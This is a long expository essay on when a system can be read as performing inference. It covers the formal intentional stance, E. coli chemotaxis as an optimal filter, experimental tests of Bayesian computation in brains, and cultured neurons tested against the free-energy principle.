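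One can interpret any system as a fatalist, because all policies are equally good in a world where success is impossible whatever the system does. For a deterministic system, which never acts at random, there is also a world in which its behaviour is the only best policy, because any departure from it would make success impossible. For instance, one could interpret a kettle that switches off at 100 degrees as believing that success is impossible unless it does exactly this. A random policy can't be the only best one, since it is a mixture of deterministic policies that would do just as well.

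These readings pass Chalmers's test, because a policy specifies responses even to inputs that never arrived. The beliefs they attribute also change in an orderly way. McGregor, timorl and Virgo's *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) proves that if a policy is best for one world, then after each step it is best for an updated version of that world. The update follows Bayes' rule, conditioning on the latest action and input, but it also conditions on success not having occurred yet, even if it has.

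Suppose a man wants at least one letter to reach his sister, who is in town with probability 0.9 and in the country with probability 0.1. He sends his first letter to the town. He should send his second to the country, because it matters only if the first one missed her. Someone who saw only the second letter might conclude that he thinks she is in the country, though he still thinks she is probably in town. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering, because the goal affects the beliefs the observer ascribes. They also show that the observer can restore ordinary updating by choosing a world in which success happens at most once, so the behaviour fits either reading.

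McGregor and colleagues describe their result about deterministic systems as, in a sense, a "no-go theorem" for approaches like that of Orseau and colleagues. It shows that asking whether a system is optimal for some goal is useless, but not that all goals take the same number of bits to describe. On the grid, specifying one of the four balloons takes 2 bits, whereas specifying one of the 4²⁴ device rules takes 48. The goal "do exactly what this rule requires" takes at least as many bits to describe as the rule itself, so the kettle's strange belief exists but doesn't give us a shorter description of what the kettle does.

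McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't yet rank readings, and suspect that the answer lies in limits on memory and thinking. One of their examples is a version of the absent-minded driver. In a simple version, the driver must go straight on at the first junction and turn at the second, but the junctions look identical and he can't remember whether he has passed one. He fails if he always turns or never turns. Tossing a coin at each junction works one time in four, and no other policy does as well. McGregor and colleagues show that no ascribed beliefs that update by value-laden filtering will fit this random policy. Taking a system's limits into account can therefore rule some readings out.

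### How a bacterium finds food

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs, separated by tumbles that turn it in a random direction. As it swims, it senses whether the concentration of a nutrient is rising or falling. When the concentration rises, it tumbles less often, so its runs towards food last longer.

A standard biochemical model of the signalling behind this has three equations:

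a = 1 / (1 + exp(f))

f = N(log L − αm)

dm/dt = F(a)

Here a is the fraction of receptors that are active, L is the concentration outside, and m is the level of methylation, a chemical modification of the receptors. N measures how strongly the receptors act together, and α is a constant. The quantity f is an ordinary chemical free energy difference, not a variational free energy. When the concentration rises, activity drops at once. Methylation then slowly increases and brings activity back to its resting level. In the model, F can be any decreasing function.

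Nakamura and Kobayashi (2020), in *A connection between bacterial chemotactic network and optimal filtering*, start from an estimation problem. A swimmer moves up or down a gradient on a line and reverses at random. It receives a noisy signal of the logarithm of the concentration. What is the probability Z that it is now heading down? Leaving out the noise, the optimal filter is

Z = 1 / (1 + exp(θ))

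θ = K log L − κμ

dμ/dt = −(R/κ) (Z − p) / (Z(1 − Z))

θ is the log odds of heading up, and μ represents the prediction from past experience. R is the sum of the two rates of reversal, p is the long-run probability of heading down, K is the strength of the signal relative to its noise, and κ is a scaling constant. Each equation matches the one in the same position in the biochemical model. One can therefore read receptor activity as the probability that the bacterium is going the wrong way, and it makes sense for tumbling to depend on that probability.

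Some parts of the match are less surprising than others. An S-shaped curve like the one for a appears whenever a two-state system is in thermal equilibrium, and whenever one writes a probability in terms of log odds. The logarithm of the concentration matches because Nakamura and Kobayashi took the swimmer's signal from the biochemical model and added noise to it.

The feedback function F is a better test. Other researchers had already measured it in living cells, and the filter determines its shape except for two parameters, p and R/κ. Nakamura and Kobayashi fitted these to the measurements and matched them well, including the gentle slope around an activity of 0.5 and the sharp drop near 1. With the fitted value of p, the filter's feedback is almost eight times as strong at an activity of 0.9 as at 0.5. For a straight line crossing zero at the same point, the ratio would be less than three.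 The fit could therefore easily have failed, although the data came before the theory.

The fitted value of p is about 0.28, which Nakamura and Kobayashi interpret as a prior expectation of usually swimming up the gradient. But 0.28 is also the resting level of activity, where the feedback is zero. Calling it a prior would mean more if someone found that bacteria in their natural surroundings spend about 28% of their time swimming down gradients.

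Nakamura and Kobayashi could check R independently, and the fitted value was too low. The fit implies about 0.034 per second, whereas observations of tumbling suggest between 0.3 and 1. With the fitted value, evidence about the bacterium's direction would stay useful for about half a minute, but real bacteria turn so often that it should be out of date within about three seconds. Nakamura and Kobayashi suggest that bacteria may tumble less in the wild, that N may be larger than the value of 6 they used, or that the network has the right structure but the wrong parameters. A larger N wouldn't be enough, because even the highest estimate they mention, 20, raises R only to about 0.11.

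The reading also makes a prediction that nobody has fitted. The optimal K is proportional to the steepness of the gradient and inversely proportional to the intensity of the noise. Since K corresponds to N, bacteria adapted to noisier signals should have receptors that act together less strongly. The biochemical equations give no reason to expect this, because N is a constant in them.

Whether *E. coli* is a good estimator overall depends on the standard of comparison. Biophysicists had long conjectured that bacteria sense about as well as physics allows, limited only by the random arrival of molecules. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, measured signalling in single cells and calculated how much it reveals about how fast the concentration is changing. In shallow gradients, the best result they measured was about 1.4% of the physical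 limit, because the cell's own signalling is noisy. In a gradient a centimetre long, a typical cell gets only about 0.01 bits of information per second.

But earlier measurements by the same group showed that the cells climb gradients at close to the highest speed that this much information allows. Assuming the best sensor that physics permits would overestimate the cell's information about seventyfold. One could predict the cell's speed quite well from its actual noise, but would have to measure that noise first.

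### Which tests concern the system?

A useful reading must at least ascribe beliefs that change with the system's state. This rules out the doorstop, which has only one state. The twelve-hour timer in the dock meets the requirement, though, because its state changes even without any observations. Once an observer has chosen a mapping, the system determines whether the beliefs vary.

How a system responds to new inputs is also a fact about the system, and it provides a more demanding test of an inferential reading. The beliefs assigned to the system must help predict what it does. Correct changes in those beliefs after each input aren't enough, because an observer can arrange them in advance, as the paper strip shows. The river circuit fails when the waves get rougher because it keeps giving the gauge's readings the same weight. The bacterium would pass one such test if its receptors turned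 out to follow the rule for K.

A system's history of design or selection can help to choose between readings that fit its behaviour equally well. If the circuit's builder picked the resistors after finding that the river's level and the gauge's error both had a variance of 1, that is a reason to ascribe the confident belief instead of the vague one. For *E. coli*, Mattingly and colleagues note that steering by chemical gradients gives cells an advantage where nutrients are unevenly spread. But selection favours an accurate Z only as far as accuracy helps cells find food, so it can't guarantee that R will have the optimal value.

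Fixing the model before fitting it is a rule for researchers, and the bacterium's feedback curve would be the same if Nakamura and Kobayashi had chosen the filter after looking at the data. But the order affects how much the fit should impress everyone else. The governor's constants came from the engine's own equations, so that fit was guaranteed. The fit to the bacterium's feedback curve had only two adjustable numbers, so it could easily have failed.

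Simplicity depends most on what the observer wants. For the bacterium, the filter is no shorter than the biochemical model, since the equations have the same form. It is simpler only in that it replaces an unspecified curve with a formula and two numbers. That doesn't help a biologist who has already measured the curve and wants to know how this cell will respond to a pulse of nutrient. But she can use the filter as a starting point for guessing how a related species in steeper gradients might differ.

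## What would show that a brain carries out inference, and what has been found?

Nakamura and Kobayashi could compare the signalling that steers *E. coli* with an optimal filter term by term because three equations describe that signalling. Nobody can write down the equations of a brain, so evidence that a brain carries out inference has to come from what people and animals do, from recordings of some of their neurons and, in a few cases, from interfering with those neurons.

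The river circuit's gain, the fraction of the gauge's reading that goes into the estimate, is 1/2 however rough the waves are. If the river's level has variance 1 and the gauge's error has variance v, the correct gain is 1/(1 + v), which falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when v doubles from 1 to 2. A gain that falls as v rises would therefore be evidence that a system represents the gauge's unreliability and uses it.

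The circuit's mistake hardly affects its accuracy. The average squared error of an estimate with gain g is (1 − g)² + g²v. For v = 2, this is 0.67 with the correct gain and 0.75 with the old one, compared with 1 for an estimate that ignores the gauge. An animal can therefore perform close to the optimum without responding to the change at all, so experimenters need to measure the gain itself.

Finding the right gain at each noise level isn't conclusive either. The circuit could be given a second resistor that produces a gain of 1/3 and a switch with two positions, "calm" and "rough", so that it holds a table with two entries. An animal that practises a task for thousands of trials could build up a similar table by trial and error, and in the practised conditions it would give the same answers as Bayes' rule. *Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) lists a related objection to Bayesian accounts of perception,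 that researchers mistake people's sensitivity to uncertainty for a representation of it.

A better circuit would have a float that measures the waves and turns a variable resistor, keeping the input resistance in proportion to v so that the gain is right for any waves. The resistance in this circuit carries the uncertainty. You can check that it affects the estimate by turning the resistor by hand on a calm day, and the estimate should fall just as if the waves had risen. With a brain, we have to find out whether it works more like the circuit with the float or the one with the switch, and which neurons, if any, do what the resistor does.

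### Unpractised combinations

In 2009 Maloney and Mamassian proposed a test, which they called Bayesian transfer, to distinguish using a lookup table from applying Bayes' rule. People practise two tasks until they are very good at them, then face a new combination of the same elements. *A Biased Bayesian Inference for Decision-Making and Cognitive Control* recommends the test as a way of making Bayesian models falsifiable.

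For the river, one practised task might have a prior variance of 1 and an error variance of 1, which gives a gain of 1/2. The other might have a prior variance of 4 and an error variance of 2, which gives a gain of 2/3. If the experimenter swaps the error variances, the correct gains become 1/3 and 4/5. Someone who has learned the priors and the error variances can use the new gains immediately, which isn't possible after learning only the two old gains.

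Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, asked people to find a hidden target from a cloud of dots scattered around it. The target came from one of two distributions, which people learned during the task. At first the clouds had either a low or a medium spread, and widely spread clouds appeared only after the third of five blocks. Anyone using Bayes' rule should have trusted the widely spread clouds less from the start, but people did not give them significantly less weight than the medium ones. When the experimenters told people how variable the two target distributions were, people did trust the new clouds less, but their weighting was still far from ideal.

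*Are we really Bayesian?* reports a similar shortfall. In one experiment, people were given a familiar prior with a kind of cloud they had previously seen only with a different prior. They changed their weighting in the right direction, but by less than Bayes' rule requires. Another group was given new spreads and did better when the new spread lay between two practised ones than when it lay outside the practised range.

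A learned table with some smoothing would produce that last result. If the gain is 1/2 for an error variance of 1 and 1/3 for a variance of 2, a straight line through these two points gives 0.42 for a variance of 1.5. The correct value is 0.40, so hardly any experiment could detect the difference. For a variance of 3, however, the line gives 0.17 and the correct value is 0.25.

But people who apply Bayes' rule to a bad estimate of the noise would also fall short. *Humans use underestimates of auditory spatial and temporal uncertainty for perceptual inference* reports such a case in its title. Someone who believes the error variance is 1 when it is 2 will use a gain of 1/2, just like the fixed circuit. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to vary the noise over a wide range and see whether the gain falls as the noise rises, even if the gain is always somewhat too high.

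### Marr's levels and the Bayesian wars

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for an information-processing system. The computational level describes the problem and its ideal solution, such as estimating the river's level as s/2. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps that lead to the answer, and the implementation level describes the physical parts. Bogacz's network and the river circuit solve the same problem at the computational level, but they differ at the algorithmic and implementation levels, since the network's estimate overshoots and the circuit's doesn't.

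Most Bayesian models of human behaviour belong to the computational level, and researchers have argued at length over whether that is a weakness. In 2011 Jones and Love criticised what they called Bayesian Fundamentalism, the practice of explaining behaviour from the environment and the ideal solution with little attention to mechanism. A year later Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, described three kinds of Bayesian. Extreme Bayesians, who are rare, think that psychology should study only the computational level. Methodological Bayesians use ideal performance only as a benchmark. Theoretical Bayesians think that the mind itself carries out or approximates Bayesian computations. According to Bowers and Davis, this last view is true only if the mind stores priors as probability distributions, estimates likelihoods from incoming data, multiplies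 the two, and does this for at least some alternative hypotheses.

Bowers and Davis complained mainly that Bayesian models are too flexible. Objects seem to move more slowly when contrast is low. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson explained this in 2002 with a version of the changed-noise test. A faint image gives a noisier measurement of speed, so a prior that favours slow speeds pulls the estimate down further. Later experiments found that fast objects can seem to move even faster at low contrast. Stocker and Simoncelli answered that such results would also fit a prior that rises again at high speeds. Bowers and Davis object that nobody had an independent reason for either prior.

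This objection is valid for every test in which the noise changes. If you choose the prior afterwards, you can usually find one that fits the new gain. Measuring the prior separately avoids this problem. *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* (Griffiths, Chater and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which researchers collected the real distributions of various quantities and used them directly to predict people's guesses.

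Griffiths and colleagues also say that Bowers and Davis misunderstand what the models are for. They compare a Bayesian model to aerodynamics, which helps to explain how birds fly without describing bone or muscle. A good match between behaviour and the ideal solution suggests why people behave as they do, just as aerodynamics suggests why wings have their shape, but it doesn't imply that people compute the solution. Griffiths and colleagues consider such computation impossible for many real problems, such as exact inference about smells from about 1,000 kinds of olfactory receptor. They doubt that theoretical Bayesians, as Bowers and Davis define them, exist.

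In their rejoinder, Bowers and Davis (2012) complained that researchers in practice take a model's success as evidence both for this kind of explanation and for the claim that people are close to optimal. They had already collected quotations to support a further charge, that researchers infer Bayesian mechanisms from good performance. In one, Körding and Wolpert wrote that approximately optimal behaviour "makes it likely" that the nervous system's algorithm supports Bayesian computations. So at least some Bayesians have made a claim about mechanism.

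The four requirements of Bowers and Davis are also less clear than they look. Griffiths and colleagues cite a model by Shi and others in which people remember past examples and activate those that resemble what they now observe. For example, someone might remember three past levels of the river, −1, 0 and 1, when the gauge reads 2. Weighting each memory x by exp(−(2 − x)²/2), which is larger for memories closer to the reading, gives an average of 0.79. With thousands of memories, the average approaches the exact answer of 1. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that such an algorithm need not be intrinsically Bayesian. Yet the collection of memories acts as a prior, the weights act as a likelihood, and both cause the estimate. If an experimenter found this arrangement in a brain, and the weighting became less selective as the gauge became less reliable, it would be reasonable to call it inference.

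Philosophers have also debated how literally to take Bayesian models of perception. Colombo and Seriès argued in 2012 that scientists should, for now, treat these models as instruments for predicting and organising data, because the models did not yet describe neural mechanisms. Michael Rescorla defends realism, the view that a Bayesian model's success is a reason to think the mind contains something like the model's priors and likelihoods.

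An experiment by Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004) supports the realist. People normally assume that light comes from above when they judge shapes from shading. In the experiment, they touched shapes that felt the way the shading would suggest if the light came from a different direction. This shifted their assumption, and the shift carried over to a separate task in which they judged how light or dark a surface was. We would have no reason to expect this transfer if the prior existed only in a formula for the first task. But people may have carried over a single preferred direction rather than a whole distribution.

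### How spikes could carry uncertainty

In 2006 Ma, Beck, Latham and Pouget proposed a simple way for neurons to represent more than a best guess. Each neuron in a population responds most strongly to its own preferred value of a stimulus, such as the angle of a line, and less strongly to other values. If the responses fall off as a bell curve of width w, if the spike counts vary randomly in the way statisticians call Poisson, and if the preferred angles cover the range evenly, then the likelihood of each angle is a normal distribution with

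mean = Σ rᵢ sᵢ / Σ rᵢ and variance = w² / Σ rᵢ

where rᵢ is the number of spikes from neuron i and sᵢ is its preferred angle. So the pattern of spikes gives the best guess and their total number gives its reliability. With a width of 20 degrees, a hundred spikes give a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and twenty-five spikes give 4. To combine two independent sources of evidence, a later group of neurons only has to add up the spikes. This is a probabilistic population code.

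If brains carry out something like inference, an experimenter should be able to read an animal's uncertainty from its neurons on a single trial and use it to predict what the animal will do. Walker, Cotton, Ma and Tolias tested this in *A neural basis of probabilistic computation in visual cortex* (2020). Monkeys saw a striped pattern and decided which of two categories it came from. The stripes' angles were centred on the same value in both categories but varied more in one than in the other.

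In a task like this, uncertainty affects the right choice. Let the narrow category have variance A, the wide one variance B and the measurement error variance v. An ideal observer picks the wide category when the measured angle x, counted from the centre, satisfies

x² > [ ln((B + v)/(A + v)) + 2 ln(P_narrow/P_wide) ] / [ 1/(A + v) − 1/(B + v) ]

If the narrow and wide categories have standard deviations of 3 and 15 degrees, their prior probabilities are equal and the measurement error is 2 degrees, the boundary lies at 6.3 degrees. If the measurement error rises to 8 degrees, the boundary moves out to 11.6 degrees. An observer who is less sure of the angle should therefore choose "narrow" for some readings that would otherwise be classed as "wide".

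Walker and colleagues recorded from many sites in monkeys' primary visual cortex, V1, and trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity on each trial into a likelihood function over angles. The width of this function helped to predict the monkeys' choices trial by trial. This held even among trials with the same contrast, so the monkeys weren't just following a learned rule such as "be more careful with faint patterns". This is some of the best evidence for a mechanism claim about a brain, because it links changes in the animal's internal uncertainty to what the animal does.

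### The readout fallacy

The likelihood functions in that experiment came from a network the scientists had trained, and a sufficiently powerful network can compute a posterior from anything that contains the evidence. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, use the term "readout fallacy" for concluding from such a result that the neurons themselves represent the posterior. The strip of paper that records the gauge's readings is the extreme case, because anyone can work out the correct belief from it even though the paper performs no inference.

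The proposed remedy is to check what information the neurons have discarded. If the river stays the same, the correct belief is N(2/3, 1/3) whether the gauge reads 2 and then 0 or 1 both times. A system that stores only the belief ends up in the same state after either sequence, whereas the strip ends up in different states.

Kalburge and Lengyel applied this idea to artificial networks that Orhan and Ma had studied in 2017. In one task, a network received spikes from two populations of 50 simulated neurons, which responded to the same stimulus with varying strength, and had to estimate the stimulus. Orhan and Ma froze the trained network and connected it to a larger network with a third source of evidence. The larger network combined all three sources optimally. Kalburge and Lengyel point out that this doesn't prove the frozen part represented its own uncertainty, because a part that merely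 copied its inputs would have done equally well, so successful transfer has the same weakness as successful decoding.

They then trained two further sets of networks on the hidden activity, one to recover the exact posterior and the other to recover the raw input. If a network had condensed its evidence into a belief, the first set should have succeeded and the second should have failed. But the raw input was about as easy to recover from the estimating network as from a copying network. When they trained the estimating network on a narrow range of signal strengths and tested it on others, it performed much like an observer that gets the mean right but always assumes the same width, which is also a limitation of the river circuit.

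The results were more surprising for a task where the network had to track a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The noise variance differed between trials, and the network was not given its value. With only 13 hidden neurons for sequences of 40 measurements, the network couldn't store everything. It still estimated well, but the posterior was harder to recover from its activity than from a simple buffer of the most recent measurements. Reducing the network to five hidden neurons didn't change this.

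These results call for caution about inference in brains but don't rule it out. Each network learned a single task, whereas an animal uses the same senses for thousands, which may favour a more general code. Requiring neurons to discard everything except the posterior is also strict, since a doctor who keeps the test results has still made a diagnosis. Kalburge and Lengyel allow for this with a weaker standard, which requires only that the posterior be available through a weighted sum of the activity, but most of their networks didn't consistently meet that either. The exception was the task of combining two sources, where the raw input already meets the standard because of the spike formula above.

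The objection applies only partly to Walker and colleagues' result. V1 is early in the visual system and keeps much of its input, so decoding a likelihood from it reveals little about what V1 computes. But the width of the decoded likelihood also predicted the monkey's choices, which the strip of paper can't do, so something between V1 and the monkey's response depends on that uncertainty or on something closely related to it.

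### Whose uncertainty is it?

In 2023, Lange and colleagues drew a further distinction between the probabilities that a scientist decodes from neurons and any that the brain encodes. In the decoding sense, a population of neurons is Bayesian if somebody can compute from it how probable each value of the stimulus is. In the encoding sense, the brain has its own model, with its own hidden causes, and the neurons represent how probable those causes are.

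The variable a scientist decodes from V1 can differ from the variables V1 represents. A scientist who shows a monkey striped patterns wants to measure V1's uncertainty about the angle of the stripes. But monkeys rarely see isolated stripes outside the laboratory, and V1 may represent something more like the strength of each small edge in each part of a natural scene. The scientist can still calculate a probability for the angle from V1's activity, much as you could estimate the time of day from a courtyard's temperature even though nothing in the courtyard keeps track of time.

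In *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* (2024), Haefner, Savin and colleagues, who support rival theories, point out that the retina already contains information about probabilities, since one can always apply Bayes' rule to its activity. They therefore count neural activity as a representation of probabilities only if it maps to probability distributions and what the neurons do next follows the rules of probability under that same mapping. Virgo and colleagues demand a similar consistency of their interpretations, but the requirement here concerns particular neurons and what other neurons do with their output.

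Haefner and colleagues compare three families of codes: the population codes described above, distributed distributional codes, and sampling codes. In a distributed distributional code, each neuron's activity represents the average of some function of the hidden variable. For the belief N(1, 1/2) about the river, one neuron might signal the average of x, which is 1, and another the average of x², which is 1.5. The variance is then 1.5 − 1² = 0.5. In a sampling code, the activity at each moment represents one guess drawn from the posterior, and the variation among guesses represents the uncertainty.

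Neurons in visual cortex respond differently each time an animal sees the same picture, and the sampling idea treats this variability as a signal rather than noise. Orbán, Berkes and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex*, predict that the variability directly encodes perceptual uncertainty. Festa, Aschner and colleagues (2021), in *Neuronal variability reflects probabilistic inference tuned to natural image statistics*, found that a model of inference fitted to natural images accounts for several features of the variability in macaque V1. According to Hénaff, Boundy-Singer and colleagues (2020), in *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability*, neurons encode a visual feature in their average response and uncertainty about it in fluctuations in response strength.

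These theories are hard to tell apart. Lowering the contrast of an image can make neurons both less active and more variable, so the same recording may fit both a population code and a sampling code. Haefner and colleagues note that few studies compare several codes directly. Some of the codes may also be compatible, since the same neurons could sample from a posterior over the brain's own variables while a scientist reads their activity as a population code for the angle of a pattern.

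It is also unclear what early sensory areas would represent. *An Information-Theoretic Framework For Optimizing Experimental Design To Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes* (2026) contrasts the hypothesis that these areas represent only the likelihood, which is combined with the prior at later stages, with the hypothesis that they already represent the posterior. If the gauge reads 2, the likelihood is centred on 2 whatever the prior, but the posterior mean is 1 for a prior variance of 1 and 1.5 for a prior variance of 3. An experiment could therefore test the two hypotheses by changing the prior, keeping the stimulus the same and measuring whether the early response changes.

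### Priors in the wrong place

In *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, mice reported whether a pattern had appeared on the left or the right of a screen. The probability that it would appear on a given side switched between 0.2 and 0.8 in blocks of trials. The mice worked out from experience which block they were in, and this improved their choices. The experimenters could read a mouse's current expectation from activity in between a fifth and a third of the brain regions they recorded, including the primary visual cortex and an area that relays signals from the eyes to the cortex. This is some evidence that the brain carries out inference at every stage, rather than adding the prior just before it acts.

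A signal that reflects a prior may still have nothing to do with Bayes' rule. Under Bayes' rule, how much the prior should count depends on the noise. Subramanian, Pearson and Sommer (2026), in *Selective encoding of priors for flexible categorization but not Bayesian inference*, tested for this dependence in two monkeys.

When you move your eyes, the image on your retina jumps, and your brain has to work out whether anything in the world moved as well. In one experiment, monkeys looked from one point to another while a blurry spot on the screen sometimes jumped, and then reported whether it had jumped. The colour of the point they looked at indicated whether the probability of a jump was 0.2 or 0.8. When the spot jumped, it moved by an amount drawn from a wide distribution around zero, and on the other trials it hardly moved. The ideal observer therefore uses the same formula as for Walker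 and colleagues' task.

The experimenters made the task noisier in two ways. Blurring the spot more made the image itself noisier. Eye movements added noise because vision gets worse during them, so the experimenters compared trials with and without an eye movement.

In both cases an ideal observer should rely more on colour as the noise increases. The standard deviation of the displacement was 2.5 degrees on jump trials and 0.2 degrees on the others. According to the formula, a monkey with a measurement error of 0.4 degrees should report a jump if it sees a displacement of more than 0.38 degrees after the "likely" colour, or more than 1.13 degrees after the "unlikely" one. With an error of 0.9 degrees, it should always report a jump after the "likely" colour, but only above 2.17 degrees after the "unlikely" one.

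The monkeys followed this pattern for eye movements, relying more on colour when they had moved their eyes. They did the opposite for blur, relying less on colour as the spot became more blurred. Subramanian and colleagues explain this with a simple network that has learned, for each colour, how strongly each displacement counts in favour of "jumped". The weights for the two colours differ only near the boundary between the categories. Blur spreads the input over many displacements, including those where colour makes no difference, so colour has less effect.

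They also recorded from the frontal eye field, a frontal brain region that helps control eye movements. Of the 79 neurons they analysed, 46 responded differently depending on the prior, though few did so before the spot's final position came into view. The difference in response between the two priors shrank as blur increased, and it tended to shrink most in the sessions in which the monkey's use of the prior shrank most, with correlations of about 0.4. Eye movements did not significantly change this difference, even though they changed the monkeys' behaviour. So these neurons' responses reflect the prior, but they predict how the monkeys use it only where the monkeys depart from Bayes' rule.

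The result comes from one region in two animals, and Subramanian and colleagues think that other circuits may handle the Bayesian part, which is quite possible. But the general question of whether "the brain" performs inference looks badly posed, since the same monkey seems to answer one question ("did it move?") in two different ways, depending on the source of the noise.

### Adding up the evidence

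Some recordings seem to follow the steps of a calculation. Yang and Shadlen (2007) taught monkeys to choose between two coloured targets after seeing four shapes, one after another, from a set of ten. Each shape changed the odds that the red target would give a reward. A shape that is twice as common when the red target is rewarded doubles the odds for red, and one that is half as common halves them. Multiplying odds corresponds to adding their logarithms, and neurons in the monkeys' parietal cortex became more or less active as the logarithm of the odds rose or fell.

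There are 10,000 possible sequences of four shapes, so the monkeys can't have memorised an answer for each. They could have memorised one number for each of the ten shapes and added them up. But in this task, adding those numbers is the calculation Bayes' rule requires, so the memorised numbers would be part of the inference instead of an alternative to it. The task doesn't test whether the same neurons would adjust if the evidence became less reliable without warning, for instance because the shapes were hard to make out.

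Rohe and Noppeney used brain scans to look for the stages of a related inference in people. When you hear a voice and see a mouth move, you have to judge whether they belong together before combining their positions. *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* summarises their results. Visual and auditory areas mostly reflected what each sense indicated separately. Posterior parietal areas reflected an average weighted by reliability, and areas further forward reflected the final estimate, which allows for the possibility that the voice and the mouth are separate. Recordings of electrical activity showed these stages occurring in the same order. The free energy description of a room doesn't provide an ordered series of stages like this. But each area's activity is only correlated with a quantity in the model, and the scans average over huge numbers of neurons, so they can't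 show which cells use the quantity.

### Turning the resistor by hand

Correlations can't show whether a quantity affects what the brain does. Testing that requires changing the quantity and observing the result, which is now possible in mice with techniques that use light to switch on chosen neurons. In *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference*, Shin, Ogando and colleagues (2025) used these techniques to study illusory contours, which are edges that you see in the gap between suitably arranged shapes although nothing is drawn there. They found neurons in V1 that responded to an illusory bar but not to the pieces of the picture that suggest it. Switching on these neurons while the screen showed no such picture recreated the pattern of activity that the illusory bar normally produces in V1.

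So some neurons in V1 help cause a representation of something the eye never received, which is close to what Helmholtz had in mind. But the experiment didn't vary the uncertainty, and a network can complete a familiar pattern without using probabilities. The experiment also measured the effect on other V1 neurons, not on the mouse's decisions.

To do the equivalent of turning the river circuit's resistor by hand, an experimenter would find the neurons that seem to carry the width of a likelihood, change their activity while the picture stays the same, and check that the animal moves its category boundary by the amount given by the formula. If the animal's best guess also changed, the experimenter would have altered the evidence as well as its reliability. This is difficult because in a population code the same spikes carry both the evidence and its reliability.

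The evidence best supports a modest version of the claim that the brain carries out inference. In some tasks, such as classifying striped patterns, V1 carries information about how uncertain the animal should be, and this information, or something that varies with it, affects the choice. Parietal neurons in trained monkeys track a running total of the evidence. Much less evidence supports the stronger version, in which neurons represent whole distributions, combine them with priors and pass on posteriors in a form that any other task could use. The human transfer experiments are evidence against this version, at least for newly learned priors. A smoothed table of past answers explains their results about as well as a poor approximation to Bayes' rule does.

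The predictions of these accounts would differ most clearly if experimenters produced the same uncertainty in different ways. Learned rules are usually tied to a particular cue, such as contrast, blur or the spread of some dots, whereas Bayes' rule depends only on how unreliable the measurement is. Hénaff and colleagues found that fluctuations in the strength of visual neurons' responses follow uncertainty largely regardless of its source, as one would want from a neural version of the variable resistor. But Subramanian and colleagues found that monkeys treated noise from blur differently from noise from eye movements, so even if visual cortex has such a signal, later stages don't always use it as Bayes' rule requires.

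## Do cultured neurons show that free energy is minimised?

With neurons in a dish, experimenters can choose every input and record the network from the start of its training. They can't control everything a brain senses, and it has been learning for months or years before anyone records from it. Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, trained rat neurons this way and concluded that free energy minimisation predicts how they learn. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a review of research on such cultures, calls this study the most direct evidence yet that such cultures perform variational inference.

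### Two hidden sources

Isomura and colleagues placed about half a million cortical cells from rat embryos in a dish with 64 electrodes in its floor. After about ten days, the cells had connected into a network.

A computer then simulated two hidden sources, setting each to on or off at random every second. Thirty-two electrodes delivered these signals to the neurons as electrical pulses. Half of the electrodes copied source 1 with 75% probability and source 2 with 25% probability, and the other half did the reverse. The task resembles listening to two people talking at once through 32 microphones that each pick up a mixture. Each session presented 256 patterns of pulses and ended with a rest of about four minutes. A hundred sessions took roughly 14 hours. The main results come from 30 experiments on 21 cultures.

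Without reward or correction, some neurons came to fire more when source 1 was on than when it was off, and others did the same for source 2. A drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which many synapses need in order to change, reduced this effect. Isomura, Kotani and Jimbo had already reported such learning in 2015, in *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation*, and much of the 2023 data comes from that study.

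So the cultures learned something about the hidden sources. The harder question is whether free energy explains how they did it.

### A neuron that follows Bayes' rule

The theory starts from a standard simplified neuron. Let x be its activity, between 0 and 1. Let oᵢ be 1 if electrode i delivers a pulse and 0 if it doesn't, let Wᵢ be the strength of the connection from that electrode, and let h set how easily the neuron fires. Then

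dx/dt ∝ −ln(x/(1 − x)) + Σ Wᵢoᵢ + h

The activity x settles where ln(x/(1 − x)) equals Σ Wᵢoᵢ + h. If x is a probability, the left side is its log odds, which Bayes' rule also calculates by adding up evidence.

For example, an electrode that mostly copies source 1 pulses 87.5% of the time when source 1 is on and 12.5% of the time when it is off, allowing for source 2. A pulse therefore multiplies the odds that source 1 is on by 7, and its absence divides them by 7. A neuron with W = 2 ln 7 and h = −ln 7 does the same calculation. Its activity settles at 0.875 after a pulse and 0.125 without one, which are the correct probabilities that source 1 is on if it is on half the time.

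The neuron also has to learn W. Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston (2022), in *Canonical neural networks perform active inference*, assume that activity and connection strengths both descend a single cost function, L. They find L by integrating the activity equation, and the slope of L then gives a learning rule. For the excitatory part of the connection, W₁, the rule is

dW₁/dt ∝ ⟨xo⟩ − ⟨x⟩Ŵ₁

The angle brackets are averages over time, and Ŵ₁ is W₁ converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The first term is Hebbian, meaning it strengthens a connection when the input and the neuron are active together. The second term keeps the connection from growing without limit. Learning stops when Ŵ₁ equals ⟨xo⟩/⟨x⟩, the share of the neuron's activity that coincides with a pulse. This share is 0.875 for a neuron that is active exactly when source 1 is on, and an ideal observer would learn the same value for the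 electrode.

Written out in full, L has the same form as the variational free energy F of an observer who believes that hidden on-off sources cause the pulses. The match is exact apart from terms that become negligible over many trials.

| In the network | In the inference |
| --- | --- |
| Activity of the neurons | Posterior probability that each source is on |
| Strengths of the connections | Learned probabilities of a pulse when a source is on or off |
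| Part of the firing threshold that doesn't depend on the connections | Prior probability that each source is on |
| Strengths before learning | Prior beliefs about the probabilities of a pulse |
| Cost function L | Variational free energy F |

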